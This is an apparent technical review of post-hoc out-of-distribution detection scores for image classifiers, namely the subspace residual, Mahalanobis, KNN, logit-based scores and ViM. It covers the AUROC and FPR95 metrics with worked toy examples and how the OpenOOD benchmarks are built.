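# Subspace-residual and feature-distance scores for out-of-distribution detection: what the benchmarks show

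## Out-of-distribution detection and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model resembles the data the model learned from. For an image classifier, an input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the classes and the kind of data in the training set, and OOD otherwise. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain types of skin lesion. In clinical use, it receives a picture of a different skin condition, or one with no lesion, and still returns one of its lesion types. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the name of the task in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution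 Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They also proposed a baseline method that is still hard to outperform.

### Why a classifier always picks one of its classes

A neural network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, using weights that the network learned in training. The numbers that a chosen layer produces for one input form its feature vector. Unless stated otherwise, that layer is the last one before the classifier's output. Write the feature vector as $x$. The final step multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, which has one column for each class, and adds a constant $b$ for each class:

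$$l = W^\top x + b$$

The entries of $l$ are the logits, one unnormalised output per class. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}},$$

and the class with the largest probability becomes the label.

This procedure has no option for "none of these". The probabilities over the known classes sum to one even when the picture shows something else. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model with nothing crab-like in its training set, which might confidently label a picture of a crab "clapping".

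A classifier can assign a high probability to one class even when an image is unfamiliar, because the exponential in the softmax magnifies gaps between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class 67%, and raising the 2 to 5 gives it 98%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that the problem affects ReLU networks more broadly. A ReLU unit passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so a network of such units is piecewise linear. Far enough from the training data, in almost any direction, the network stays within a single linear piece, where the gaps between logits grow with distance and the top probability climbs towards 100%. Pixel values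 are bounded, though, so a photograph cannot lie arbitrarily far away, and the result is a weaker guide to photographs than to unbounded inputs.

Computing probabilities from a feature vector also loses information, so it matters whether a detector uses the features, the logits or the probabilities. If the feature vector has more entries than there are classes, it can change in some directions without changing any logit, because $W^\top$ maps those directions to zero. The softmax then discards the overall level of the logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

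### Convolutional networks, vision transformers and pretraining

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image, so each grid responds to the same local pattern at every position. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes. The network usually averages over positions to get the final feature vector. ResNet-50 is a standard example with 50 layers. The "residual" in its name refers to connections that skip over layers and is unrelated to the residual score for OOD detection.

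A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and treats them as a sequence. At every layer, it updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the other patches' vectors, so distant parts of the image can influence each other from the first layer.

Developers often pretrain either kind of network on a large, general dataset and then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on the task at hand. Wang and colleagues tested a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. "The training data" is ambiguous for such a network, but by convention the 1,000 fine-tuning classes define ID. An animal outside them counts as OOD even if pretraining included hundreds of correctly labeled photographs of it.

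### What a detector adds

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input, calls the input OOD if $S(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$, and calls it ID otherwise (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5*). Each method defines its own score, such as the distance from the training features or the lack of a large logit. The threshold determines how cautious the system is. Wang and colleagues describe the usual choice, which accepts 95% of a held-out set of ID images. After rejecting an input, the system can call a person, move to a safe state or decline to answer (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

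Measuring a detector also requires a rule for what counts as OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if no object from any ID class appears in it, even in the background. A change in appearance alone does not make an image OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID if the classifier has a dog class, because the correct label is still available.

Residual, distance and logit scores are all post-hoc, meaning they are computed from a finished classifier's features or outputs without retraining it. The classifier keeps its accuracy, and the same score can be used with many architectures. Distance scores still need stored training features or statistics of them. The alternative to post-hoc scoring is to train the classifier differently, with a special loss or with examples of outliers. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, such training methods did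 well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs with ten and a hundred classes, but post-hoc scores on ordinarily trained networks performed best on ImageNet-1K.

### AUROC and FPR95 on twenty images

Accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector. If 99 inputs in 100 are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so chance gives 50% and perfect ordering 100%. They offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, in which above 90% is excellent, 80–90% good, 70–80% fair and 60–70% poor.

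Suppose score A gives ten ID images the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 13, and ten OOD images the values 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. There are 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD image at 9 outscores eight ID images, those at 11 and 12 outscore nine each, and the other seven outscore all ten. That makes 8 + 18 + 70 = 96 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 96%.

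FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the single threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and a later survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), define it this way. With only ten ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, so the threshold must be just above 13. The OOD images at 9, 11 and 12 are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 30%.

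On the same twenty images, a second score, B, ranks eight of the OOD images above every ID image but the other two below every ID image.

| Score | ID values | OOD values | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–8, 10, 13 | 9, 11, 12, 14–20 | 96% | 30% |
| B | 3–12 | 1, 2, 13–20 | 80% | 20% |

A has the better AUROC and B the better FPR95. Two OOD images that B gets completely wrong lower its AUROC sharply, but FPR95 counts each accepted OOD image once, however low its score. An ID image with a very high score affects FPR95 more than AUROC. Moving A's highest-scoring ID image from 13 to 21 lowers its AUROC from 96% to 89% but raises its FPR95 from 30% to 100%. This example exaggerates the effect because it has only ten ID images. The ImageNet-1K test of Zhang and colleagues has 45,000, so 2,250 of them may lie above the threshold. A single unusual image then has almost no effect, but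 a large number of odd-looking ID images with high scores still raises FPR95.

AUROC and FPR95 can also rank real detectors differently. On Swin, a type of vision transformer, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 92.88% for the residual score and 87.77% for energy, a logit score. But energy had a slightly better FPR95, at 35.08% against 37.38%. A detector with a respectable AUROC can also perform badly at a particular threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a softmax-based detector, on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with photographs of house numbers as the OOD images. Its AUROC was 89.90%, but it accepted 50.92% of the house numbers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

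Readers who compare FPR95 across papers have to check which group counts as "positive". Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. On the toy images, this version gives A 20% and B 100%, which reverses their ranking. AUROC is the same under either convention. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn about the mismatch but seem to make a mistake about it themselves. They list *ViM* among the papers that count OOD as positive, although the threshold described there retains 95% of a validation set of ID images. One practical reason to count ID as positive is that the threshold then depends on ID data alone, so the same threshold applies to every OOD test set, as it would have to in use.

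Neither measure alone determines how many alarms will be false. If 100 of 10,000 images are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches 70 of them and wrongly rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID images.

Both measures also ignore the width of the gap between the two groups of scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose adding the area under the threshold curve, which averages the two error rates over all thresholds and so rewards a wide gap. It requires scores between 0 and 1, and stretching the scale changes its value. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so they are suitable for comparing, for example, an unbounded distance with a probability. This is a good reason for benchmarks to keep them.

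The softmax was still useful in the noise experiment because of how it ordered the inputs. The digit classifier gave noise a probability of 91%, which is useless as a measure of confidence, but it usually gave real digits a higher probability, and the maximum probability separated the two with an AUROC of 90%.

### Near and far

Some OOD inputs are much easier to detect than others, so benchmarks split them into groups. In *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the near-OOD sets contain new classes in much the same style of image as the training data. The far-OOD sets also have an obvious change of style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD.

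On ImageNet, a photograph of a northern elephant seal is a near-OOD input. ImageNet-1K has a sea lion class, but elephant seals lack the external ears that sea lions have, so Bitterwolf and colleagues count them as outside the class. A picture of a striped surface from a texture collection is a far-OOD input.

The ImageNet test sets don't strictly follow this distinction, because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say what is semantically close to a thousand varied classes and instead sorted the sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly by construction. For example, their far group includes plant photographs from the nature site iNaturalist, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the residual score does poorly on these photographs because they require fine distinctions between similar classes.

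Even this rough split can reverse a ranking. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 76.02% for the maximum softmax probability and 71.10% for the nearest-neighbour score, which measures distance to the training features. On far-OOD, the nearest-neighbour score leads, 90.18% to 85.23%. Changing the model can also reverse a ranking. Averaged over the four test sets of Wang and colleagues, the residual score leads energy by 84.14% to 78.48% on BiT, a convolutional network. On the ViT, which differs from BiT in both pretraining and architecture, energy leads by 94.90% to 92.93%. A single ranking would hide both reversals, so the choice of score should take into account the model and the kind of shift.

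## What residual, Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and logit scores measure

Rankings can reverse because the scores measure different properties of the same feature vector. Every score is computed for each new input, but all except the logit scores must first be fitted once to the training data. In the formulas below, higher values mean that an input looks more OOD. Many papers use the opposite sign, so anyone copying a formula has to check its sign convention.

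### Logit scores

Logit scores need no fitting, because the classifier has already computed everything they use. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, list the three common ones. With the signs turned so that higher means more OOD, they are

$$S_{\text{MSP}} = -\max_k p_k, \qquad S_{\text{max}} = -\max_k l_k, \qquad S_{\text{energy}} = -\ln \sum_k e^{l_k}.$$

The negative maximum logit and the energy depend on the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Adding 10 to every logit lowers both scores by 10.

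Energy and maximum logit are closely related. Energy uses the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is never below the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, about 6.9 for 1,000 classes. For logits of 5, 1 and 0, it is 5.02. The two scores differ most when many classes fit about equally well. If fifty classes share the same top logit, the log-sum is at least 3.9 above it, so the image counts as more familiar under energy than one with the same top logit and no close competitor.

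### The residual score

A feature vector with 2,048 entries is a point in a 2,048-dimensional space, and the training features usually fill only part of that space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions and orders them by energy, meaning the sum of the squared coordinates of the training features along each direction. The residual score then works as follows:

1. Subtract a centre $c$ from every training feature and stack the results as the rows of a matrix $X$.
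2. Compute the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, which are the PCA directions, and keep the $D$ with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. For a new input, subtract $c$, project onto those $D$ directions and measure the length of what is left over.

$$S_{\text{res}}(x) = \big\lVert (x-c) - UU^\top (x-c) \big\rVert$$

The product $UU^\top(x-c)$ is the best reconstruction of the centred feature from $D$ coordinates, so the score is a reconstruction error. The score also equals the length of the centred feature's component in the discarded directions. For ordinary PCA, this follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) prove the same for PCA applied after a non-linear transformation of the features in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

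Papers differ in the centre they use. Fang and colleagues subtract the mean of the training features, as in standard PCA. Wang and colleagues subtract the point $o = -(W^\top)^{+} b$, where $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that also exists for non-square matrices. When features are measured from $o$, the logits become $W^\top(x-o)$, without the constant $b$. This is exact when some feature vector makes every logit zero. A network with more classes than features may have no such vector, and $o$ is then only the closest fit. The choice of centre can change the subspace. If the training mean lies far from $o$, much of the energy around $o$ comes from that offset, and one of the $D$ directions mostly describes the offset.

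Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, point out that projecting an OOD feature onto the subspace can move it right next to the training data. A detector that models only the features inside the subspace would then see it as normal, because only the part discarded by the projection distinguishes it from the training data.

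The formula doesn't use class labels, but a variant does. In *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022) fit a separate subspace to each class, and they used this version for their reported OOD results. They recommend a single global subspace when there are many classes with few images each, or when there are no labels.

### The Mahalanobis score

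Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat each class as a Gaussian cloud around its own mean. The fitting stage computes the mean $\mu_k$ of each class, subtracts from every training feature the mean of its class, and estimates one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from all the differences together:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k \sum_{i \in \text{class } k} (x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_k\, (x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_k).$$

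Here $n$ is the number of training images. The formula gives a squared distance, which ranks inputs the same way as the distance. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ expresses each deviation in units of the usual spread, so a deviation of 0.5 along a direction with standard deviation 0.1 counts as five standard deviations and adds 25 to the squared distance.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to the softmax. If the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the probability of each class given $x$ would be a softmax over linear logits. The reverse does not follow, since other distributions can lead to the same softmax, and Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. Their supporting evidence is that, on a 34-layer ResNet, assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance is about as accurate as the softmax. This tests the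 boundaries between classes, but provides little evidence about the outer edges of the class distributions, where a detector has to set its threshold. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) separately check whether each class is Gaussian and whether all classes share one covariance.

The algebra behind the link also explains what the Mahalanobis score adds to the logits. For Gaussian classes of equal size, the matching logits are $l_k = \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}x - \tfrac12 \mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$. Expanding the squared distance gives

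$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x - 2\max_k l_k.$$

The term $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. It is the only term that grows when $x$ moves in a direction that affects no logit. In this idealised case, the Mahalanobis score is therefore a logit score plus a term for the whole feature vector. A trained classifier's weights may not produce these ideal logits, so the identity is only a guide for real networks.

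The name "Mahalanobis" covers two versions of the score. Wang and colleagues use the plain version, computed from the last layer. Lee and colleagues also change each image slightly to lower its distance, and they combine scores from several layers. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, these additions raised the AUROC from 93.92% to 99.14%.

### The same directions with different weights

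The residual and Mahalanobis scores are easiest to compare when all the training features form a single Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along the $i$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$, from largest to smallest, and let $a_i$ be the coordinate of $x-\mu$ along it. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, write the squared Mahalanobis distance as a sum over these directions. With the mean as its centre, the squared residual is a sum over the same coordinates:

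$$\text{squared Mahalanobis} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}, \qquad \text{squared residual} = \sum_{i=D+1}^{N} a_i^2.$$

The residual uses only the low-variance directions and does not divide each squared deviation by the variance. A deviation along one of the top $D$ directions therefore adds nothing to it, however large. Among the remaining directions, those with more variance contribute more. For example, if two of them have standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05, and an input is three standard deviations from the mean along both, each deviation adds 9 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but they add 2.25 and 0.0225 to the squared residual.

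Dropping the division avoids a numerical problem. When $\lambda_i$ is close to zero, a small error in estimating it produces a large error in $a_i^2/\lambda_i$. Ndiour and colleagues (2022) report that the 512-dimensional last-layer features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 have a rank of only 85, meaning that the training features span 85 directions. The covariance then has no inverse, so a Mahalanobis score needs a pseudoinverse or a small added variance. Some detectors divide by $\lambda_i$ only within the discarded directions.

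The comparison is exact only for a single Gaussian. The usual Mahalanobis score uses the within-class covariance, whereas the residual takes its directions from the total energy, which also includes the distances between class means. A direction that separates the classes can have little within-class variance but high total energy, so the two methods can rank directions differently. The directions can also differ, because class means that lie at an angle to the within-class directions tilt the principal subspace towards them.

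### The relative Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, so a large deviation in just one is harder to detect when there are many. For an ID feature that fits the Gaussian model in $N$ dimensions, the squared distance to its own class mean averages $N$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2N}$. An extra 25 from one direction stands out in three dimensions, where the standard deviation is about 2.4, but not in 2,048 dimensions, where it is 64.

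Ren and colleagues found a similar effect with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. In the 120 directions with the most within-class variance, the OOD images had clearly larger average distances than the ID images. In the remaining directions the averages were about the same, but together those directions made up a large part of the total, and the AUROC was only 74.98%. Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training features regardless of class, and subtract the distance to it:

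$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_k\, (x-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu_k) - (x-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (x-\mu_0).$$

Up to a constant, this is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the feature's likelihood under the all-class Gaussian to its likelihood under the best-fitting single-class Gaussian. Along a direction where the class means coincide, $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma_0$ agree and the two terms nearly cancel. In the experiment, the low-variance directions then contributed almost nothing to the score, and the AUROC rose to 81.08%.

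Ren and colleagues conjecture that the top directions carry features that distinguish classes, and the others carry features common to ID and OOD images. They supported this with simulated data in which ID and OOD differed along a single class-separating direction. The plain score reached 83.13% and the relative score reached 100%. The simulation shows that the mechanism works when the conjecture is true, but it doesn't test OOD inputs that differ along a direction shared by all classes. For those inputs, the subtraction removes the useful signal along with the noise.

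### The nearest-neighbour score

The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) assumes neither a subspace nor a Gaussian. It stores the training features, usually scaled to length one, and measures the distance from the new feature to the $k$-th closest of them:

$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad z = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert},$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest scaled training feature. The method can follow clouds of any shape, provided that there are enough training points to fill them.

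With a small $k$, a few stray training images can make an unfamiliar region look populated, while a large $k$ averages over a wider neighbourhood. Müller and Hein's 2024 comparison uses $k = 1{,}000$ on ImageNet-1K. The training set has about 1,281 images per class, so if the classes form separate clouds, the 1,000th neighbour lies towards the far side of the nearest cloud. At that setting, KNN measures closeness to a whole class more than to any particular image.

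### ViM, a residual and an energy in one score

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), the hybrid that Wang and colleagues propose, treats the residual as the logit of one extra class called "OOD". The residual is on a different scale from the logits, so they multiply it by a constant $\alpha$, the average maximum logit on training images divided by the average residual on the same images. The softmax probability of the extra class is the score. A transformation that preserves the order of the inputs turns it into

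$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \alpha\, S_{\text{res}}(x) - \ln \sum_k e^{l_k},$$

which is the scaled residual minus the log-sum that they call the energy. An input therefore looks more OOD if it lies far outside the principal subspace or if its logits are low.

The constant $\alpha$ gives the two parts equal average size on training data, but they may not be equally useful. Wang and colleagues tested other weights by multiplying $\alpha$ by a range of factors on a BiT network and a ViT. They judged the unmodified value best overall, though another value could work better on individual test sets.

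### Two classes in three dimensions

A small example shows how the scores disagree. Suppose features have three coordinates, and two equally common classes have means (6, 0, 0) and (−6, 0, 0). Within each class, the coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 0.1. The classifier uses only the first coordinate, with logits $x_1$ and $-x_1$.

The total energy per training image is 37 along the first coordinate, 1 along the second and 0.01 along the third. The distance between the classes accounts for 36 of the 37. With $D = 2$, the principal subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, and the residual is the absolute value of the third coordinate. The training mean and Wang and colleagues' origin are both (0, 0, 0), so the choice of centre makes no difference here.

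Consider the points (6, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0). The limits in the table accept 95% of ID inputs.

| Score | Limit | (6, 0, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.196 | 0.5, rejected | 0, accepted |
| Squared Mahalanobis | 7.81 | 25, rejected | 36, rejected |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 2.84 | −0.97, accepted | 36, rejected |
| Maximum logit | −4.36 | −6, accepted | 0, rejected |
| Energy | −4.36 | −6, accepted | −0.69, rejected |
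| ViM | 8.9 | 31.6, rejected | −0.69, accepted |

The point (6, 0, 0.5) is five standard deviations from its class mean in the third coordinate, which doesn't affect the logits. Its logits therefore equal those of the class mean, and every logit score, including the maximum softmax probability, accepts it as in-distribution. The relative Mahalanobis score accepts it too. The third coordinate adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but its variance is the same within classes as overall, so subtracting the distance under the overall distribution cancels the 25.

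The point (0, 0, 0) lies halfway between the classes, six standard deviations from each. Its logits are tied, so its top probability is 50%, whereas 95% of ID inputs exceed 99.98%. But the point lies in the principal subspace, so its residual is zero. Fitting a separate subspace to each class would not help here, because both classes spread across the same plane.

KNN easily rejects (0, 0, 0), since most training points are several units away. This example uses unscaled features because a zero vector cannot be scaled to length one. Whether KNN rejects (6, 0, 0.5) depends on the amount of data. The point is about 0.5 from the plane where the training features cluster, so it stands out only if the $k$-th neighbours of ordinary ID points are closer than that. This condition is hardest to meet for points near the edge of a class. A rough calculation suggests that it requires about 160 training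 points per class for $k = 1$ and about 1,600 for $k = 10$.

ViM's failure on (0, 0, 0) is less obvious, because the energy alone rejects the point. Since $\alpha$ is about 75, ordinary variation in the third coordinate changes the ViM score by more than the complete loss of the logits does. The example exaggerates this effect because it discards only one direction, while a real network discards hundreds. If the noise in those directions is largely independent, the length of the residual varies much less relative to its average. Even so, combining two scores doesn't guarantee detecting every point that either would detect alone.

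Wang and colleagues motivate ViM by noting that the residual doesn't show which class an input resembles, if any, and that the logits omit information about directions to which the classifier gives no weight. Their measurements on BiT suggest that real images can resemble the halfway point to some degree. Plant photographs from iNaturalist had an average residual of 4.65, the smallest of their four OOD sets, compared with 8.16 for textures.

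The argument about unweighted directions is weaker for some transformers, which have fewer features than classes. A ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so its 1,000 logits can retain everything in the feature vector. If a logit score misses an OOD input in such a model, it is probably because the score reduces the 1,000 logits to a single number.

### How many directions to keep

The residual depends on $D$, which can be too large or too small. In the example, $D = 3$ makes every residual zero. Setting $D = 1$ adds the second coordinate to the residual and raises the 95% limit from 0.196 to about 1.96, so (6, 0, 0.5) passes as ID. The best $D$ discards only the directions in which ID features barely vary, but the energies of real features often fall gradually, with no obvious cutoff.

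Wang and colleagues use $D = 1{,}000$ when the feature vector has more than 1,500 entries and $D = 512$ otherwise. As a guide, they suggest setting $D$ to the number of classes, on the idea that each class occupies roughly one direction. If there are fewer features than classes, they suggest between a third and two thirds of the feature dimension. For the ViT's 768 features, that is 256 to 512, so their setting of 512 is at the top of the range.

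They also plotted performance against $D$ for BiT and the ViT and found only small changes over a wide range of values. However, the plot is for ViM, whose energy term doesn't depend on $D$, so it is weaker evidence that the residual alone is equally stable.

A ResNet-18 has 512 features, so following the rule and setting $D = 512$ keeps every direction and leaves no residual. Müller and Hein's 2024 version avoids this by setting $D$ to half the number of features for networks with fewer than 768. It also reserves $D = 1{,}000$ for networks with at least 2,048 features, so a network with 1,800 gets 512 directions instead of the 1,000 it gets under the original rule. Two papers can therefore report different "residual" results for the same network.

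Another approach is to keep enough directions to retain a fixed share of the variance. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 of Ndiour and colleagues, retaining 99.5% takes only 29 of the 512 directions. Keeping half of them, 256, would far exceed the training features' rank of 85, so the training residuals would be zero apart from rounding error. ViM divides by the average training residual to obtain $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ would be meaningless.

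Someone has to choose the retained share. In their 2020 experiments, Ndiour and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet, a set of OOD images separate from the final test sets, to guide the choice. Their method therefore had help from OOD examples, which a fixed rule does not use.

### Memory and running time

The scores differ most in what they have to store. For a network with 2,048 features trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, the formulas imply the following:

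| Score | Stored in addition to the classifier | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy | nothing | 0 |
| Residual or ViM, with $D = 1{,}000$ | centre and directions, plus $\alpha$ for ViM | 2.1 million |
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 class means and one covariance | 6.2 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | the same, plus a global mean and covariance | 10.4 million |
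| KNN | 1,281,167 training features | 2.6 billion |

Fang and colleagues compared the storage and time needed by KNN and a PCA reconstruction error on a ResNet-50. KNN needed about 20 GiB and 15.6 milliseconds per image, even with a library built for fast neighbour search. The PCA reconstruction error, computed on features scaled to length one, needed about 22 MiB and 0.035 milliseconds. The 20 GiB corresponds to eight bytes per number, so four-byte numbers would halve it. Storing only a sample of the training features would reduce it further, but the sample would have to be very small to bring storage close to 22 MiB.

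Wang and colleagues timed the scoring stage on a CPU, with the features already extracted. Scoring the 17,632 images of OpenImage-O, one of their OOD test sets, took 1.70 seconds with the residual, 1.49 seconds with ViM and 2,135 seconds with Mahalanobis. ViM includes a residual calculation, so its slightly shorter time must come from the implementation or from timing noise.

The implementation probably also explains much of the Mahalanobis time. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, computing the full matrix product separately for each class takes about 4.2 billion multiplications per image, roughly 2,000 times as many as the residual. The measured ratio of running times was about 1,250. The expansion of the squared distance given above needs only one full matrix product per image and one dot product per class, or about 6 million multiplications. Implemented that way, Mahalanobis should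 take only a few times as long as the residual, so the slow timing is a poor reason to reject it.

Fitting requires one pass over the training images to collect their features, but a sample of them can be enough. Wang and colleagues estimated the principal subspace and the Mahalanobis statistics from 200,000 of the 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Ndiour and colleagues fitted the subspaces on 20% of the CIFAR-100 training data and in most cases lost less than one percentage point of AUROC.

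## How the benchmarks are built and what distorts their rankings

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evaluation settings of more than 100 OOD detection papers and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets, which makes results hard to compare. OpenOOD is meant to solve this with shared datasets, code and tuning rules. Yang and colleagues released the first version in 2022 with 35 methods, and version 1.5 supports 40.

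### The two versions of OpenOOD

The first version of OpenOOD uses MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K as in-distribution (ID) datasets. Version 1.5 drops MNIST and adds ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that needs less computing power.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (v1.5) | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
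| CIFAR-100 (v1.5) | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K (v1.5) | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K (v1) | Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O | Textures, MNIST, SVHN |

SVHN contains house numbers, Places365 contains scenes, and Species contains wildlife photographs. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes. Between the two versions, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O moved from the near group to the far group, so a "near-OOD" result on ImageNet from 2022 is not comparable with a later one.

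Yang and colleagues ran every method once, on a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained three networks per method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and reported the mean and standard deviation. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.20 points for KNN but 2.40 for Mahalanobis, so chance in training could explain a two-point gap between Mahalanobis and another score. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues used one pretrained copy each of a ResNet-50, a ViT-B/16 and a small Swin transformer from torchvision, so those results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

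For each adjustable setting, both versions keep the value with the highest AUROC on validation images. In the first version, Yang and colleagues try five common values per setting. Version 1.5 uses 1,000 ID validation images for each CIFAR dataset and 5,000 for ImageNet-1K. For OOD validation, it uses 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes for CIFAR and 1,763 OpenImage-O images for ImageNet-1K.

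Version 1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the training classes to the in-distribution test images. Most of the detectors tested lose more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K when these images are added.

Zhang and colleagues also host an online leaderboard that accepts entries from other researchers. Its rankings can therefore differ from those in the published tables, which have not changed since October 2024.

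### OpenImage-O and NINCO

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on four OOD sets for ImageNet-1K: 17,632 images from OpenImage-O, 5,160 from Textures, 10,000 from iNaturalist and 2,000 from ImageNet-O. They built OpenImage-O themselves from the test set of OpenImage-V3, whose 125,436 images were gathered from Flickr without a list of class names. Human labellers picked out the OOD images one by one. The images in Textures and iNaturalist were instead selected by tag, and a tag describes only part of what a picture contains.

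ImageNet-O puts the maximum softmax probability at a disadvantage because its creators chose images to which a ResNet-50 gave a high softmax probability. Zhang and colleagues object to the set for this reason. Wang and colleagues found that residual and Mahalanobis scores did well on ImageNet-O while every score based on logits or probabilities lagged behind, and they took this as evidence that logits lack useful information. The selection of images could account for part of this pattern, although their test used BiT, a different convolutional network. ImageNet-O is one of the four datasets in their average, so the average probably favours feature-based scores.

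The first version of OpenOOD includes all four of these sets. Version 1.5 drops ImageNet-O and keeps the other three as far-OOD sets. One of its two near-OOD sets is NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which Bitterwolf and colleagues built from 5,879 images in 64 classes. Species supplies 35 of the classes, a collection of food photographs supplies seven, and smaller sources supply the rest.

Bitterwolf and colleagues first used dictionary definitions and biological classifications to decide whether each candidate class overlapped with an ImageNet class. They read the ImageNet labels broadly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because one label includes the word "orangutan", even though it also gives the scientific name of the Bornean species. They then checked every image themselves and removed any that showed, or might show, an object from a training class. They also removed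 images where the supposed OOD object was missing, such as photographs of animal tracks.

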